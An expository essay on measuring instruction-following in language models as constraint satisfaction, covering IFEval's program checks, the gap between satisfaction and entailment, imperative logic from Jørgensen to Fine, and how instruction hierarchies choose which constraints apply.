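# Constraint satisfaction as a test of instruction-following in language models, and its limits for soft preferences

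## Instructions as conditions an output can be tested against

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply, called the output. People mostly use these models by giving them instructions, and researchers use the term "instruction-following" for how well the output fits what the person wanted. Constraint satisfaction is an attempt to make this vague term exact. It treats each instruction as a condition that an output either meets or fails to meet, and a model has followed its instructions when its output meets all of them.

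Prompts are now usually conversations in which each message is labeled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly sets out how the company's models should behave, has five such labels. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages are the model's replies, and tool messages contain what other programs return, such as the text of a web page. Academic papers tend to use "system message" more loosely, for any standing instructions that come before the user's words. Under either usage, a single reply may have to satisfy several parties at once.

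### The request and its constraints

Most instructions combine a request with constraints. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the request, which is the task the user wants done, from the constraints, which are conditions the response has to satisfy. A sample prompt in Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, part of a UK government collection of model tests, contains both. The model has to summarise the Wikipedia article on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, without commas, and with at least three highlighted sections. The summary is the request, and the rules on length, commas and highlighting are the constraints. An essay about someone else could satisfy all the constraints without fulfilling the request.

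A more ordinary example is "Summarise the report in exactly three sentences, as JSON with the key 'summary', without the word 'crisis', in a tone suited to a company board." (JSON is a text format that stores values under named keys so that other software can read them.) The task is to summarise the report, and the other four phrases are constraints on the summary.

| Constraint | Outputs that meet it | What a short program can do |
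|---|---|---|
| Exactly three sentences | Those whose summary has three sentences | Split the text at sentence ends and count |
| JSON with the key "summary" | Those that parse as JSON and contain that key | Run a standard parser and look up the key |
| No "crisis" | Those in which the word does not occur | Search the text, ignoring capitals |
| Tone suited to a company board | No agreed boundary | Very little |

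A dozen lines of code would cover the first three rows. The code tries to parse the output as JSON and returns a fail if it can't. Otherwise it counts the sentences in the "summary" text and searches that text for the banned word. Parsing comes first because an output that is not valid JSON has no "summary" text to check.

Before writing those lines, someone has to settle a few small questions, such as whether the three sentences must be the whole output or only the text under the key, and whether the ban on "crisis" extends to "crises". *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) calls the part of the output that a constraint covers its scope. Requiring a paragraph in French anywhere in a document is different from requiring French in section 2.1, and a checker has to test for the one the user meant.

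No word list or sentence counter can check whether the tone suits a board, and a board in a funeral business may not want the same tone as a board in computer games. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) separate hard constraints from soft ones by how they can be verified. Hard constraints, such as length and format, can be verified by deterministic rules or code, which always give the same text the same verdict. Soft constraints, such as style and coherence, require reading for meaning, so Zhang and colleagues use an LLM judge, a second language model that they ask whether the output meets the condition. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, make nearly the same division under the names "logic" and "semantic". They add that a semantic verdict holds only relative to the particular model that gave it and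 the settings under which that model ran.

Tone is better treated as a soft preference than as a constraint, because an output can match the requested tone more or less closely. A judge can turn this into a pass or a fail by picking a cut-off.

### The formal criterion

*Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) maps each instruction I to a constraint φ(I), which defines the set of valid outputs. For the ban on "crisis", this set contains every text without that word. The set is infinite and nearly all of its texts would be useless as summaries, but it is trivial to test whether a given output o belongs to it.

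Compliance then means

o ⊨ φ(I) for every I in A.

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and A is the applicable set, meaning the instructions that remain after higher-ranking ones override any that conflict with them. In Yang and colleagues' example, a system message demands JSON and the user asks for plain text, so the demand for JSON stays in A and the request for plain text is removed. Logicians also use ⊨ for entailment between statements, but Yang and colleagues explicitly say they do not mean that here.

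Because each constraint is a set, an output that satisfies every constraint lies in the intersection of the sets. Adding an instruction can shrink that intersection or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. If the new instruction empties the intersection, as JSON and plain text would if both stayed in force, no output can comply, however good the model is. Su and colleagues use a more general form, joining constraints into a formula with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", which can also express an instruction like "use a table, or, if there are no figures, a list". The plain intersection is the case where the constraints are joined only by "and".

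A verifier is a procedure that takes an output and a constraint and returns pass or fail. Yoon and colleagues write it as a function v(c, y) that equals 1 if and only if the response y satisfies the constraint c. A particular piece of code may not meet that specification. For example, if a summary must have three sentences, a counter that treats the full stop after "Inc" in "Acme Inc. lost money" as the end of a sentence returns a false fail for a summary that has three. A counter that misses a sentence because it ends without a full stop may return a false pass for a summary that has four.

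Yang and colleagues blur this distinction when they define satisfaction as satisfaction "under an instruction-induced verifier". Taken literally, this definition makes the verifier infallible, because an output satisfies the instruction whenever the verifier passes it. That may be harmless for running a benchmark, where the test items and the way of marking them are fixed, but not for a user who wanted three sentences, because the verifier can miscount. φ(I) should therefore stand for what the instruction means, and the verifier for an attempt to test it.

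### What the criterion assumes

Yang and colleagues call their formula a direct and verifiable criterion for whether a model follows its instructions. They say the criterion doesn't depend on the model's internals or training, and that it replaces optimisation over soft preferences with a test of whether the output satisfies all the constraints together.

The most secure part of this approach is its independence from the model being tested. A verifier takes only the output and the constraint as inputs, so whoever runs it needs no access to the model's weights and no knowledge of its training. The same dozen lines of code could check a summary written by any company's model or by a person. However, a test that looks only at the output cannot check instructions about how the model should work. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually, where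 nothing in the final text distinguishes a model that obeyed from one that skimmed.

The rest of the claim depends on four premises:

1. Each instruction induces a constraint, that is, there is a set of outputs that count as following it.
2. Someone can write that constraint down correctly.
3. A verifier decides it, returning the right verdict for any output.
4. The constraints together exhaust what the person asked for.

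The ban on "crisis" clearly defines a set of acceptable outputs, but it is reasonable to doubt that the instruction about tone does. Two people who have sat on boards for twenty years could read the same draft and disagree about whether its tone is right, without either having misunderstood the instruction. One reply is that the set exists but has a blurred edge. Su and colleagues take roughly this view, describing a semantic constraint as an implicit boundary that a model has learned from examples or prompts. But then the boundary depends at least as much on the judge as on the instruction, and a different judge would draw it differently.

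Even a precisely worded instruction can be hard to write down as a constraint. If the user banned "crisis" because the board is nervous, a summary that says "catastrophe" passes the string search but defeats the purpose of the ban. The search checks only the literal wording, whereas the *Model Spec* directs the model to respect both the explicit wording of an instruction and the intent beneath it. Yang and colleagues also define conflict between instructions by "literal content or implied intent".

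In the system that Su and colleagues built, a language model extracts the constraints from the prompt, joins them into a formula, sorts them into logic and semantic constraints, and writes a Python program for each logic constraint. If a program crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it. If those fail, the system asks a language model whether the output complies instead of running code. A theorem-proving tool derives the final verdict rigorously from its inputs, but those inputs depend on a language model's reading of the instruction.

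Checking whether an output meets a hard constraint is usually easier than stating the constraint correctly. Su and colleagues call verification of such constraints objective, which seems right when the check is searching for a word or parsing JSON.

The premise that the constraints exhaust what the person asked for is the one I would press hardest if only one could be pressed.

Definitions of instruction-following differ on whether the request itself counts as a constraint. Zhang and colleagues separate the task description from the set of constraints, and count a model as following the instruction if its output meets every constraint in the set. Three calm sentences about the weather, in valid JSON, would therefore comply with the hard part of the board example. Yang and colleagues include the request in the list, treating "write an ad for a diaper" as an atomic instruction just like "respond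 in JSON format". That makes the list complete, but someone still has to specify φ(I) for "write an ad", and no program can test whether a text belongs to that set.

The experiments in *Hierarchical Alignment* support this. For rule-following, tool use and resistance to attacks, Yang and colleagues report the share of outputs that fully satisfy all applicable constraints, as the formula prescribes. For translation and verb extraction, where they measure the quality of the task itself, they use graded scores instead of pass or fail. ROUGE-L measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference text, and F1 balances missed verbs against spurious ones.

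OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends explicit rules at length but similarly grants that they won't capture everything that matters in model behaviour. Its examples of what they miss include keeping track of a person's intent over time.

### IFEval and the first checks by program

The practice of checking by program whether a model followed instructions owes its present form to IFEval, a benchmark from November 2023. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google, introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They were dissatisfied with both of the usual ways of grading open-ended text. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a second panel may not reproduce the first panel's verdicts. Grading with a language model is cheap, but the verdicts depend on the quality of the model and can't be guaranteed correct. Zhou and colleagues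 gave "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction whose standard is unclear whoever does the grading.

IFEval avoids this problem by leaving such instructions out. It tests only what it calls verifiable instructions, which are atomic and can be checked by a simple, interpretable and deterministic program. Its 25 types were chosen because they seemed easy to verify or common in practice. Some concern length (words, sentences, paragraphs) and some concern keywords, which the response must include, avoid or repeat a set number of times. Others prescribe a language, capital letters, bullet points, a title in double angular brackets, a postscript, a closing phrase or the absence of commas. Three of the four constraints in the board example resemble types on the list, but the fourth, tone, does not. Even those three are not exact matches. IFEval's sentence counts are "at least", "around"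 or "at most" some number, and its JSON instruction requires the entire output to be wrapped in JSON but doesn't specify a key.

The benchmark has 541 prompts and is scored without a language model. Zhou and colleagues began with base prompts and appended one to three randomly chosen instructions to each. Some random combinations make no sense, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they used a language model, guided by a few worked examples, to find illogical prompts and removed them. They then had a model rephrase the remaining prompts, so that a good score would not merely reflect familiarity with one wording, and reviewed each result by hand.

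Checking was imperfect even for instructions chosen to be verifiable. Zhou and colleagues admit that very few instructions are fully verifiable, and give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may put that sentence in bold, which adds asterisks to the raw text. A plain string comparison then marks the email as a failure, though hardly any reader would agree.

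"Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models" reports two scores. Strict checking runs the verifier on the unedited output. Loose checking runs it on eight versions of the output and records a pass if any of them passes. The versions come from applying every combination of three edits, including no edits: removing the markers for bold and italics, deleting the first line (to remove openers like "Sure, here it is:"), and deleting the last line (to remove closers like "Hope it helps.").

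The original output is one of the eight versions tested, so the loose score can never be lower than the strict one. In the first results, GPT-4 followed every instruction on 76.89 per cent of prompts under strict checking and 79.30 per cent under loose checking. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.07 and 46.95 per cent. Loose checking passed only about a tenth of the prompts that GPT-4 had failed under strict checking, and a smaller share for PaLM 2 S, so stray asterisks and polite openings explain few of the failures.

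Loose checking introduces false passes, as Zhou and colleagues warn. For example, a model given a 100-word limit might write 108 words, ten of them in the first line. The output passes once that line is removed. If a second instruction requires the word "audit", and "audit" occurs only in the first line, the full text passes the keyword check and the shortened text passes the word limit. The benchmark applies the loose rule to each instruction separately, so it records both as followed, although no single version of the text follows both. Because of problems like this, Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

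Strict and loose checking accept different sets of outputs for the same instruction, and the loose set contains the strict one. Which set is closer to the formal criterion's φ(I) depends on what the output is for. If a model puts "Here is the summary you wanted:" on a line above its JSON, a person reading the reply will not mind. But a program that expects only JSON will probably crash, so the strict verdict is correct for the company that runs it.

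IFEval has had many successors. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes two of them. IFBench, from 2025, extends the method to 58 types of constraint, each with its own verification function. FollowBench, from 2024, covers style and situation as well as format, but it uses strong language models as graders and so depends on a judge, which Zhou and colleagues had set out to avoid. Program-checked benchmarks have had more influence on how people rank models. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models, assesses instruction-following only by IFBench's constraint scores.

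## How satisfaction differs from entailment

The symbol ⊨ has two standard uses. In o ⊨ φ, the form Yang and colleagues use, it means that a single output o satisfies the constraint φ. In φ₁ ⊨ φ₂, it means that one constraint entails another. A constraint φ₁ entails φ₂ if every possible output that satisfies φ₁ also satisfies φ₂. "At most 50 words" entails "at most 100 words", because any text within the first limit is also within the second. The reverse is false, because a 70-word text is within the second limit but not the first.

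If constraints are sets of outputs, the two uses become:

o ⊨ φ means o ∈ φ (membership)

φ₁ ⊨ φ₂ means φ₁ ⊆ φ₂ (inclusion)

Membership in a set is equivalent to inclusion of a one-member set. Only the text o meets the condition "be exactly this text, character for character", so that condition entails φ just when o satisfies φ. Satisfaction therefore concerns one text, while entailment usually concerns infinitely many. A 40-word summary meets both word limits, but that doesn't show that one limit entails the other. No number of such summaries would show it, though a single counterexample would refute it.

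Yang and colleagues also use entailment, which they write with the separate sign ⊢, to detect clashes between instructions.

### What the two tests cost

Testing membership means running a checker once on one text, and the time this takes depends on the kind of set. Computer scientists call sets of texts languages and classify them by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. A regular language needs only a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the text once from left to right. Word limits and bans on particular words are regular, and checking them takes time proportional to the length of the text. JSON is not regular, because its brackets can nest to any depth and a machine with a fixed number of states cannot keep track of unlimited nesting. It belongs to the next class up, the context-free languages. General methods for testing membership in a context-free language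 take time that grows at worst with the cube of the text's length, but ordinary JSON parsers are much faster.

Inclusion between two regular languages is also decidable. To test whether "at most 50 words" entails "at most 100 words", a program can run the two word counters side by side and search for a reachable pair of states in which the first counter accepts and the second rejects. The search ends because there are finitely many pairs, and here it finds none, so the entailment holds.

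No algorithm can take any two context-free grammars and always decide correctly whether the second generates every text that the first does. Even the special case of whether one grammar generates every possible text is undecidable.

Arbitrary checking programs are no easier to compare, even if each of them is certain to finish. For any program M, we can write a checker that measures an output's length, n characters, and runs M for n steps. It fails the output if M has stopped by then and passes it otherwise. This checker always finishes, and every output passes it if and only if M never stops. A general method for deciding whether "any text at all" entails the checker's condition would therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops. No algorithm can do that, a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936.

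These results rule out a general method, but many particular pairs, such as the word limits, are still easy to decide. Testing every possible output is impractical, even though real outputs have a maximum length and the task is therefore finite in principle, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ different texts of 50 words. A benchmark that scores outputs against constraints only has to run its code. If its designers also want to claim that one instruction makes another redundant, they need an argument for that particular pair.

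### Whether an answer follows from a document

Language researchers also use the term textual entailment, which means that a claim follows from a text. It does not depend on the user's formatting demands. Amazon sells a verifier that checks for entailment to companies whose chatbots answer questions about company policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models first translate the policy document into a set of logical rules, M. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the exchange into premises P, which are the facts of the customer's case, and a conclusion C, which is what the chatbot claimed. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then tests whether M and P together entail C.

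The verdict is Valid if C follows, Invalid if the negation of C follows, and Satisfiable if neither does. If the premises contradict the policy, the verdict is Impossible. The system checks for this first because contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so any answer would otherwise come out as Valid.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $50 for admission. In the low season the fee is 75 per cent of that. People over 65 get a 40 per cent discount but pay a $10 processing fee for it. Visitors may pay up to half of the final fee with credits, which are sold in fives and cost 60 cents for a dollar's worth. Using credits caps the discount at 25 per cent. Visitors also pay a 10 per cent tax on whatever they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says it is not.

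Without credits, the chatbot is right. The $37.50 fee falls to $22.50 after the discount, rises to $32.50 with the processing fee, and comes to $35.75 with tax. With credits, the discount is smaller and the fee is $38.125, but the visitor can cover $15 with credits that cost $9. This brings the total to $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which is six cents under budget. The verifier returned Satisfiable and produced both scenarios. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two language models from 2025, had wrongly classified the chatbot's answer as valid.

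The verifier labels the answer "Satisfiable" rather than wrong because the premises leave open whether the visitor buys credits. A visitor might still call it simply wrong, since there was a way to get in. The label is easy to confuse with satisfying an instruction, but it means that the claim is true in some circumstances the policy allows. It doesn't measure whether the chatbot followed an instruction. If the user had asked for a one-sentence answer, "No, $35.40 is not enough" would have fully complied.

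Amazon's verifier errs on the side of withholding approval. In its strictest setting, with policies that no person had corrected, it approved 169 of 1,131 answers that followed from the policy and 10 of 558 that did not. An approval also has limits. AWS's documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the language models may mistranslate. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the tool ignores text unrelated to the policy and cannot tell whether an answer is off-topic. For example, it might mark a student's claim to a late deadline as Valid when the claim is based on a fake doctor's note, if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake.

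Compliance and support can therefore come apart in both directions. Suppose the report in the board example states that sales fell 4 per cent, that one factory closed and that the directors expect a recovery. Leaving tone aside, all four combinations are possible:

| | Supported by the report | Not supported by the report |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliant** | `{"summary": "Sales fell 4 per cent. One factory closed. The directors expect a recovery."}` | `{"summary": "Sales rose 4 per cent. One factory closed. The directors expect a recovery."}` |
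| **Not compliant** | Sales fell 4 per cent and one factory closed. | Sales rose 4 per cent, so the crisis is over. |

The dozen lines of code for the board example can distinguish the top row from the bottom row, but not the left column from the right, because a sentence counter treats "rose" and "fell" the same. A verifier like Amazon's, with the report in place of the policy, would distinguish the columns but not the rows.

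The user could join the two tests by adding "state only what the report supports". That instruction defines a set of outputs too, namely those whose every claim the report entails, and the summary in the top right cell falls outside it. Checking one output against this constraint is still a question of membership, but answering it now requires an entailment test for each claim in the output. Membership is cheap only when the condition itself is cheap to evaluate. (Many people would say that a request for a summary includes this condition whether or not anyone writes it down.)

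### Whether one command follows from another

Entailment between instructions poses a problem that philosophers have discussed since the 1930s. Logicians usually call an inference valid if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion. Commands are neither true nor false, so on this definition nothing can follow from them, yet some commands plainly seem to follow from others. This puzzle is now known as Jørgensen's dilemma, and *Why there was no success in resolving Jörgensen’s Dilemma* (Karpov, 2013) quotes the 1938 passage in which the philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen set it out.

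Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, gives the example of a restaurant sign that forbids people to enter unless they have a reservation and are properly dressed. If you tell a well-dressed stranger not to enter without a reservation, and the stranger asks why, you can answer that this follows from the sign, and that answer seems right.

A standard reply to the dilemma replaces truth with satisfaction. You satisfy "don't enter" by staying out and violate it by going in. A second command then follows from a first if satisfying the first guarantees satisfying the second. Vranas traces this definition to Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey in 1939. For commands without an "if", it means φ₁ ⊆ φ₂. Anyone who treats instructions as sets of acceptable outputs therefore adopts this old theory and faces the objections to it.

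You can satisfy a command in this sense without acting because of it. If I order you out of the room and you leave without hearing me, you have satisfied the order, though some philosophers would say you have not obeyed it. Vranas doubts that this distinction is needed, because "get out" can also express a narrower command that you satisfy only by leaving because of the order. Output verifiers test whether the broader kind of command is satisfied. A model that never uses "crisis" in summaries will always satisfy the ban in the board example. To find out whether the ban had any effect, you would have to run the same prompt without it.

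Satisfying a command also leaves open whether the command is binding. In *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, Vranas (2011) says that you obey "Surrender!" by surrendering, whereas the command is binding if you have a reason to surrender. He defines a separate kind of validity for each. For language models, being in the applicable set is similar to being binding. An instruction hidden in a web page defines a set of outputs that satisfy it, as any other instruction does, but that gives the model no reason to follow it.

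The best-known objection to the satisfaction reply is a paradox that Alf Ross published in 1941. Anyone who posts a letter also satisfies the command "post the letter or burn it", so by the satisfaction rule, "post the letter" entails "post the letter or burn it". But an assistant who received only the second command could obey it by burning the letter. Similarly, "reply in JSON" entails "reply in JSON or in plain text", but if a developer passed on the second instruction instead of the first, the model could reply in plain text and break an application that expects JSON.

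Vranas thinks that intuitions about Ross's inference conflict and that nothing will resolve the conflict. He explains it by distinguishing two notions of validity, both defined by the reasons that support a command. The inference is valid on the weaker notion and invalid on the stronger. Kit Fine's *Compliance and Command I* (2018) goes further and defines a command's meaning by the actions that comply with it and those that contravene it. Compliance is exact, so a complying action contains nothing surplus to the command. This separates "raise an arm" from "raise one or both arms", which are identical as sets of outcomes because both are satisfied whenever at least one arm goes up. Raising both arms complies exactly with the second command, but under the first it contains a complying action plus the unrequested raising of another arm.

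A program that passes any text with at least one table makes no distinction between "include a table" and "include one or more tables". It would pass a text with nine tables, even though someone who asked for a table might not want that many. Changing the constraint to "exactly one table" would catch the extra tables, but it would be too strict, because "include a table" doesn't forbid more tables, just as "raise an arm" doesn't forbid raising both.

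Fine's approach also blocks Ross's inference from "post the letter" to "post the letter or burn it". In *Compliance and Command III*, one command contains another if it amounts to the other plus something further, as "post the letter and lock the door" contains "post the letter". If "post the letter" contained "post the letter or burn it", then "post the letter" would amount to "post the letter or burn it, and also Z", for some command Z. But whatever Z is, one way of complying with that combined command would involve burning the letter, and no exact way of complying with "post the letter" does. The argument fails if commands are treated as plain sets, because the intersection of "post or burn" with "post" is simply "post".

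This solution depends on Fine's disputed treatment of commands joined by "and". In *Compliance and Conjunction*, Elgin credits Fine with an elegant resolution of Ross's puzzle but uses counterexamples to argue that Fine's condition for complying with a joint command is not necessary. The dispute matters less to people checking outputs than to logicians, because Ross's inference is harmless as long as people use it only to build tests.

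### Weaker tests prove violations only

If nobody posted or burned the letter, then nobody posted it. So the question "was it posted or burned?" can detect that an assistant ignored the command to post it, as long as a yes is not counted as compliance.

If a constraint φ entails a test V, every output that satisfies φ also passes V (φ ⊆ V). An output that fails V therefore violates φ. But V can be weaker than φ, so an output that passes V may still violate φ, and a pass does not prove compliance.

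In the board example, a JSON object with the key "summary" must begin with an opening brace, apart from any blank space. A checker that looks only at the first visible character is very fast, and it correctly rejects an output that begins with "Sure". But it also accepts an output that begins with a brace and continues in prose, which is not a JSON object.

When several weaker tests are combined, failing any of them proves a violation. Adding tests may catch more false passes, but passing them all proves compliance only if the texts that pass are exactly those in φ. For the same reason, a model that passes V on 90 per cent of prompts meets φ on at most 90 per cent, and possibly far fewer.

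A text that passes a test stronger than the constraint complies, but one that fails may still comply. Using stronger and weaker tests together helps when the meaning of an instruction is slightly unclear. For example, if a text with a 100-word limit has many hyphens, splitting it only at spaces gives a lower count than splitting it at hyphens as well. The text breaks the limit under both rules if the lower count exceeds 100, and complies under both if the higher count is at most 100. A text with 97 words by the first rule and 104 by the second stays undecided until someone settles what counts as a word.

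All this assumes that φ really entails V. The proof takes a line or two for braces and word counts, but for soft preferences the entailment is a matter of judgement. For most company boards, a suitable tone probably entails "no emoji", which a program can check. But a company that makes stickers for messaging apps might put emoji in its board papers. In that case the entailment is false, and failing the check no longer proves that the response fails to satisfy φ.

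### Conditional instructions

Many instructions are conditional, such as "if the report mentions job losses, give the number". When the report mentions none, it is unclear whether a summary of it satisfies the instruction or the instruction does not apply.

Vranas takes the second view. He models a command as a satisfaction proposition and a violation proposition, which cannot both be true. For the instruction about job losses, the satisfaction proposition is that the report mentions job losses and the summary gives the number. The violation proposition is that the report mentions them and the summary doesn't give the number. If the report mentions no job losses, neither proposition is true, and Vranas calls the command "avoided". For an unconditional instruction, the violation proposition is the negation of the satisfaction proposition, so a single set φ captures the instruction completely.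 Some philosophers deny that commands can be avoided and would count an untriggered one as satisfied. The ordinary "if … then" of logic gives the same result, because it makes a conditional true whenever its condition is false.

Counting untriggered instructions as satisfied can inflate a model's score. Suppose a prompt contains ten conditional instructions, of which six are not triggered, and the output meets two of the other four. If the six count as satisfied, the score is 8/10. On Vranas's view, the model satisfied two instructions, violated two and avoided six, so the natural score is 2/4. Adding 90 more untriggered instructions would raise the first score from 80 to 98 per cent without any change in how the model handles the four that are triggered.

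The lower figure also has a weakness when the output determines whether the condition applies. A model can avoid "if you use a table, give it a caption" by never using tables, and the instruction is then not counted. Omitting tables may be fine, or it may force the reader to find twelve numbers in a paragraph. Reporting all three counts (two met, two violated, six untriggered) lets the reader calculate either fraction.

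The two views lead to nearly the same verdict on a whole prompt. Vranas defines a combination of two commands as violated if at least one of them is violated, avoided if both are avoided, and satisfied otherwise. On either view, then, a single violated instruction means that the whole prompt is violated. The verdicts differ only when none of the prompt's instructions is triggered, because Vranas's view counts them all as avoided and the other view counts them all as satisfied.

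The satisfaction-based definition of entailment also fails for some conditional commands. Vranas imagines a graduate admissions page that reads "if your score is at least 600, apply". This seems to imply "if your score is at least 700, apply" and clearly does not imply "if your score is at least 500, apply". The definition gets both wrong if a command counts as avoided, rather than satisfied, when its condition is not met. An applicant with a score of 650 can satisfy the first command but avoids the one about 700, so the good inference counts as invalid. Anyone who satisfies the first command has applied with a score of at least 600 and therefore also satisfies the command about 500, so the bad inference counts as valid.

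Counting untriggered commands as satisfied repairs both cases, which supports the two-valued view. But it also has the odd result that "Use JSON" entails "if you don't use JSON, insult the board", because an output in JSON never triggers the second instruction. The entailed instruction is useless as a test, and it would be terrible advice for a model that has just failed to produce JSON.

Even the step from 600 to 700 depends on how one reads the "if". Fine separates an indefeasible reading, under which further conditions never cancel a command, from a defeasible one, under which the command holds only if nothing in the situation counts against it. Someone might endorse Fine's example, "if it rains, take an umbrella", without endorsing "if it rains and there is a strong wind, take an umbrella". Everyday instructions to chatbots are often defeasible. A developer who writes "if the user writes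 in French, reply in French" probably does not want a French reply when the user asks, in French, for a cover letter in German. A program that applies the literal rule would wrongly fail the German letter.

For Fine, what complies with a conditional command is a plan, which specifies an action for each of a number of circumstances. This fits the purpose of such instructions, since a developer usually writes them for thousands of conversations. A single output shows what the model does in only one circumstance, so a summary of a report without job losses doesn't show whether the model would have given the number if there had been any. Testing that instruction takes at least two reports, one that mentions job losses and one that doesn't, and a check that the model hasn't made up a number in its summary of the second.

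## Choosing which constraints count when instructions conflict

An output o complies if o ⊨ φ(I) for every instruction I in A, the set of applicable instructions, so A must be chosen before compliance can be tested. If a developer's system message requires JSON and the user asks for plain text, a JSON reply complies when A contains only the developer's instruction and fails when A contains only the user's or both, even though the code that checks for JSON is the same in all three cases.

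### Ranking instructions by their source

The usual solution is to rank conflicting instructions by their source. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of such conflicts, puts system messages first, then user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. Tool outputs come last because they often contain text from strangers.

OpenAI calls its ranking of instructions the chain of command. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, lists the levels from highest to lowest as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. It also reports that within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and if that doesn't settle the conflict, later instructions override earlier ones.

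Yang and colleagues use three levels of authority, with 0 the highest. System messages are level 0, user messages are level 1, and tool outputs, retrieved documents and chat history are level 2. Three levels may be too few for agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that coding agents already read instruction files arranged in tiers, and proposes stating each instruction's rank in the prompt instead of inferring it from the type of message.

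### Computing the applicable set

Yang and colleagues compute A automatically. They first split the conversation into "atomic instructions", using hand-written rules to cut each message into sentences, label each sentence as a command or a statement, and merge neighbouring sentences of the same kind. Each atomic instruction takes the authority level of its message.

These "atomic" pieces can each contain several instructions. The board example ("Summarise the report in exactly three sentences, as JSON…") is a single sentence, so the rules would apparently keep it whole. If a system message required plain text, the phrase about JSON would put the entire sentence in conflict with it, and the ban on "crisis" and the request for a summary would be lost along with the JSON.

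Yang and colleagues define conflict by entailment, calling a lower-ranked instruction misaligned if satisfying it would necessarily violate a higher-ranked one. This means that no output can satisfy both instructions. They describe detecting conflicts with a language-inference model rather than a logical test. The model is a classifier trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and they record a conflict only when the label is contradiction.

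In the experiments they replaced this classifier with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, after comparing the two on 100 conflicting and 100 compatible pairs. Their figures imply that the classifier missed one conflict and raised 24 false alarms, while GPT-5-mini missed 12 and raised 9. A missed conflict leaves contradictory instructions in A, and a false alarm removes an instruction the model could have followed. False alarms add up because the method compares every pair. Ten compatible instructions form 45 pairs, so a 9 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about four false alarms.

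A solver called Z3 then decides which instructions to keep. Each instruction gets a variable z, equal to 1 if the solver keeps it and 0 if not, and the solver may keep at most one instruction from any conflicting pair. Each instruction also has a weight:

w(I) = B^(K − A(I))

Here A(I) is the instruction's authority level (not the set A), K is the depth of the hierarchy, and B is a constant. The solver searches for the permitted selection with the largest total weight.

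With K = 2 and B = 10, a system instruction weighs 100, a user instruction 10 and a tool instruction 1. Suppose the system message requires JSON, and the user asks for plain text, a summary, and no use of the word "crisis". Keeping JSON and the user's last two requests gives a total weight of 120. Keeping plain text instead of JSON gives 30. The solver therefore drops only the request for plain text.

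The ranking holds only if B is large enough. With B = 2, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. Suppose the system message says "reply with a single word", and the user asks for three sentences, a table and a list of the five largest costs. Each of the user's instructions conflicts with the system message but not with the others, so together they outweigh it by 6 to 4. With B = 10, the system message outweighs them by 100 to 30, although eleven such instructions would still outweigh it, with a total of 110. Any B greater than the number of lower-ranked instructions in the prompt is safe. Each of those instructions weighs at most 1/B as much as one ranked above it, so fewer than B of them cannot outweigh it.

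The solver's result can differ from Yang and colleagues' definition. Suppose a retrieved style guide includes the instruction "put every figure in a labelled field", which conflicts with the user's request for plain text but not with the system's requirement for JSON. The definition classes the guide's instruction as misaligned because it conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. But the solver drops the user's request, which leaves nothing that conflicts with the guide's instruction, so it keeps that instruction too, for a total of 101. This fits the stated aim of retaining as much as possible, but a checker that follows the solver would judge the same reply by a different standard from one that follows the definition.

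Finally, the system writes a new prompt that includes the selected instructions and explicitly rejects the overruled ones. The solver's guarantees do not extend to the language model's output, since the model may still ignore the new prompt.

### Conflicts that need three instructions

Checking instructions two at a time can miss conflicts among three or more. For example, a prompt might ask for "exactly three sentences", "at least 30 words in each sentence" and "at most 50 words in all". Three sentences of 30 words satisfy the first two instructions, three sentences of 15 words satisfy the first and third, and one sentence of 40 words satisfies the second and third. No response can satisfy all three, because three sentences of at least 30 words need at least 90 words and the limit is 50.

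Even a perfect pairwise detector would find no conflict here, so the solver would keep all three instructions, which no output could satisfy together. Z3 can do this arithmetic easily, but in Yang and colleagues' set-up it receives only a yes-or-no variable for each instruction and a list of conflicting pairs, not the numbers.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives a similar example, a request for exactly 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each. The program that generates Vasileva's test prompts detects the conflict with a hand-written rule that multiplies the number of sentences by the minimum length. Rules like this and lists of incompatible pairs together reject about 32 per cent of random sets of four constraints and about 98 per cent of sets of twelve. The increase shows how quickly a set can become impossible to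 satisfy as constraints are added, though these constraints are unusually fussy and real users don't pick theirs at random.

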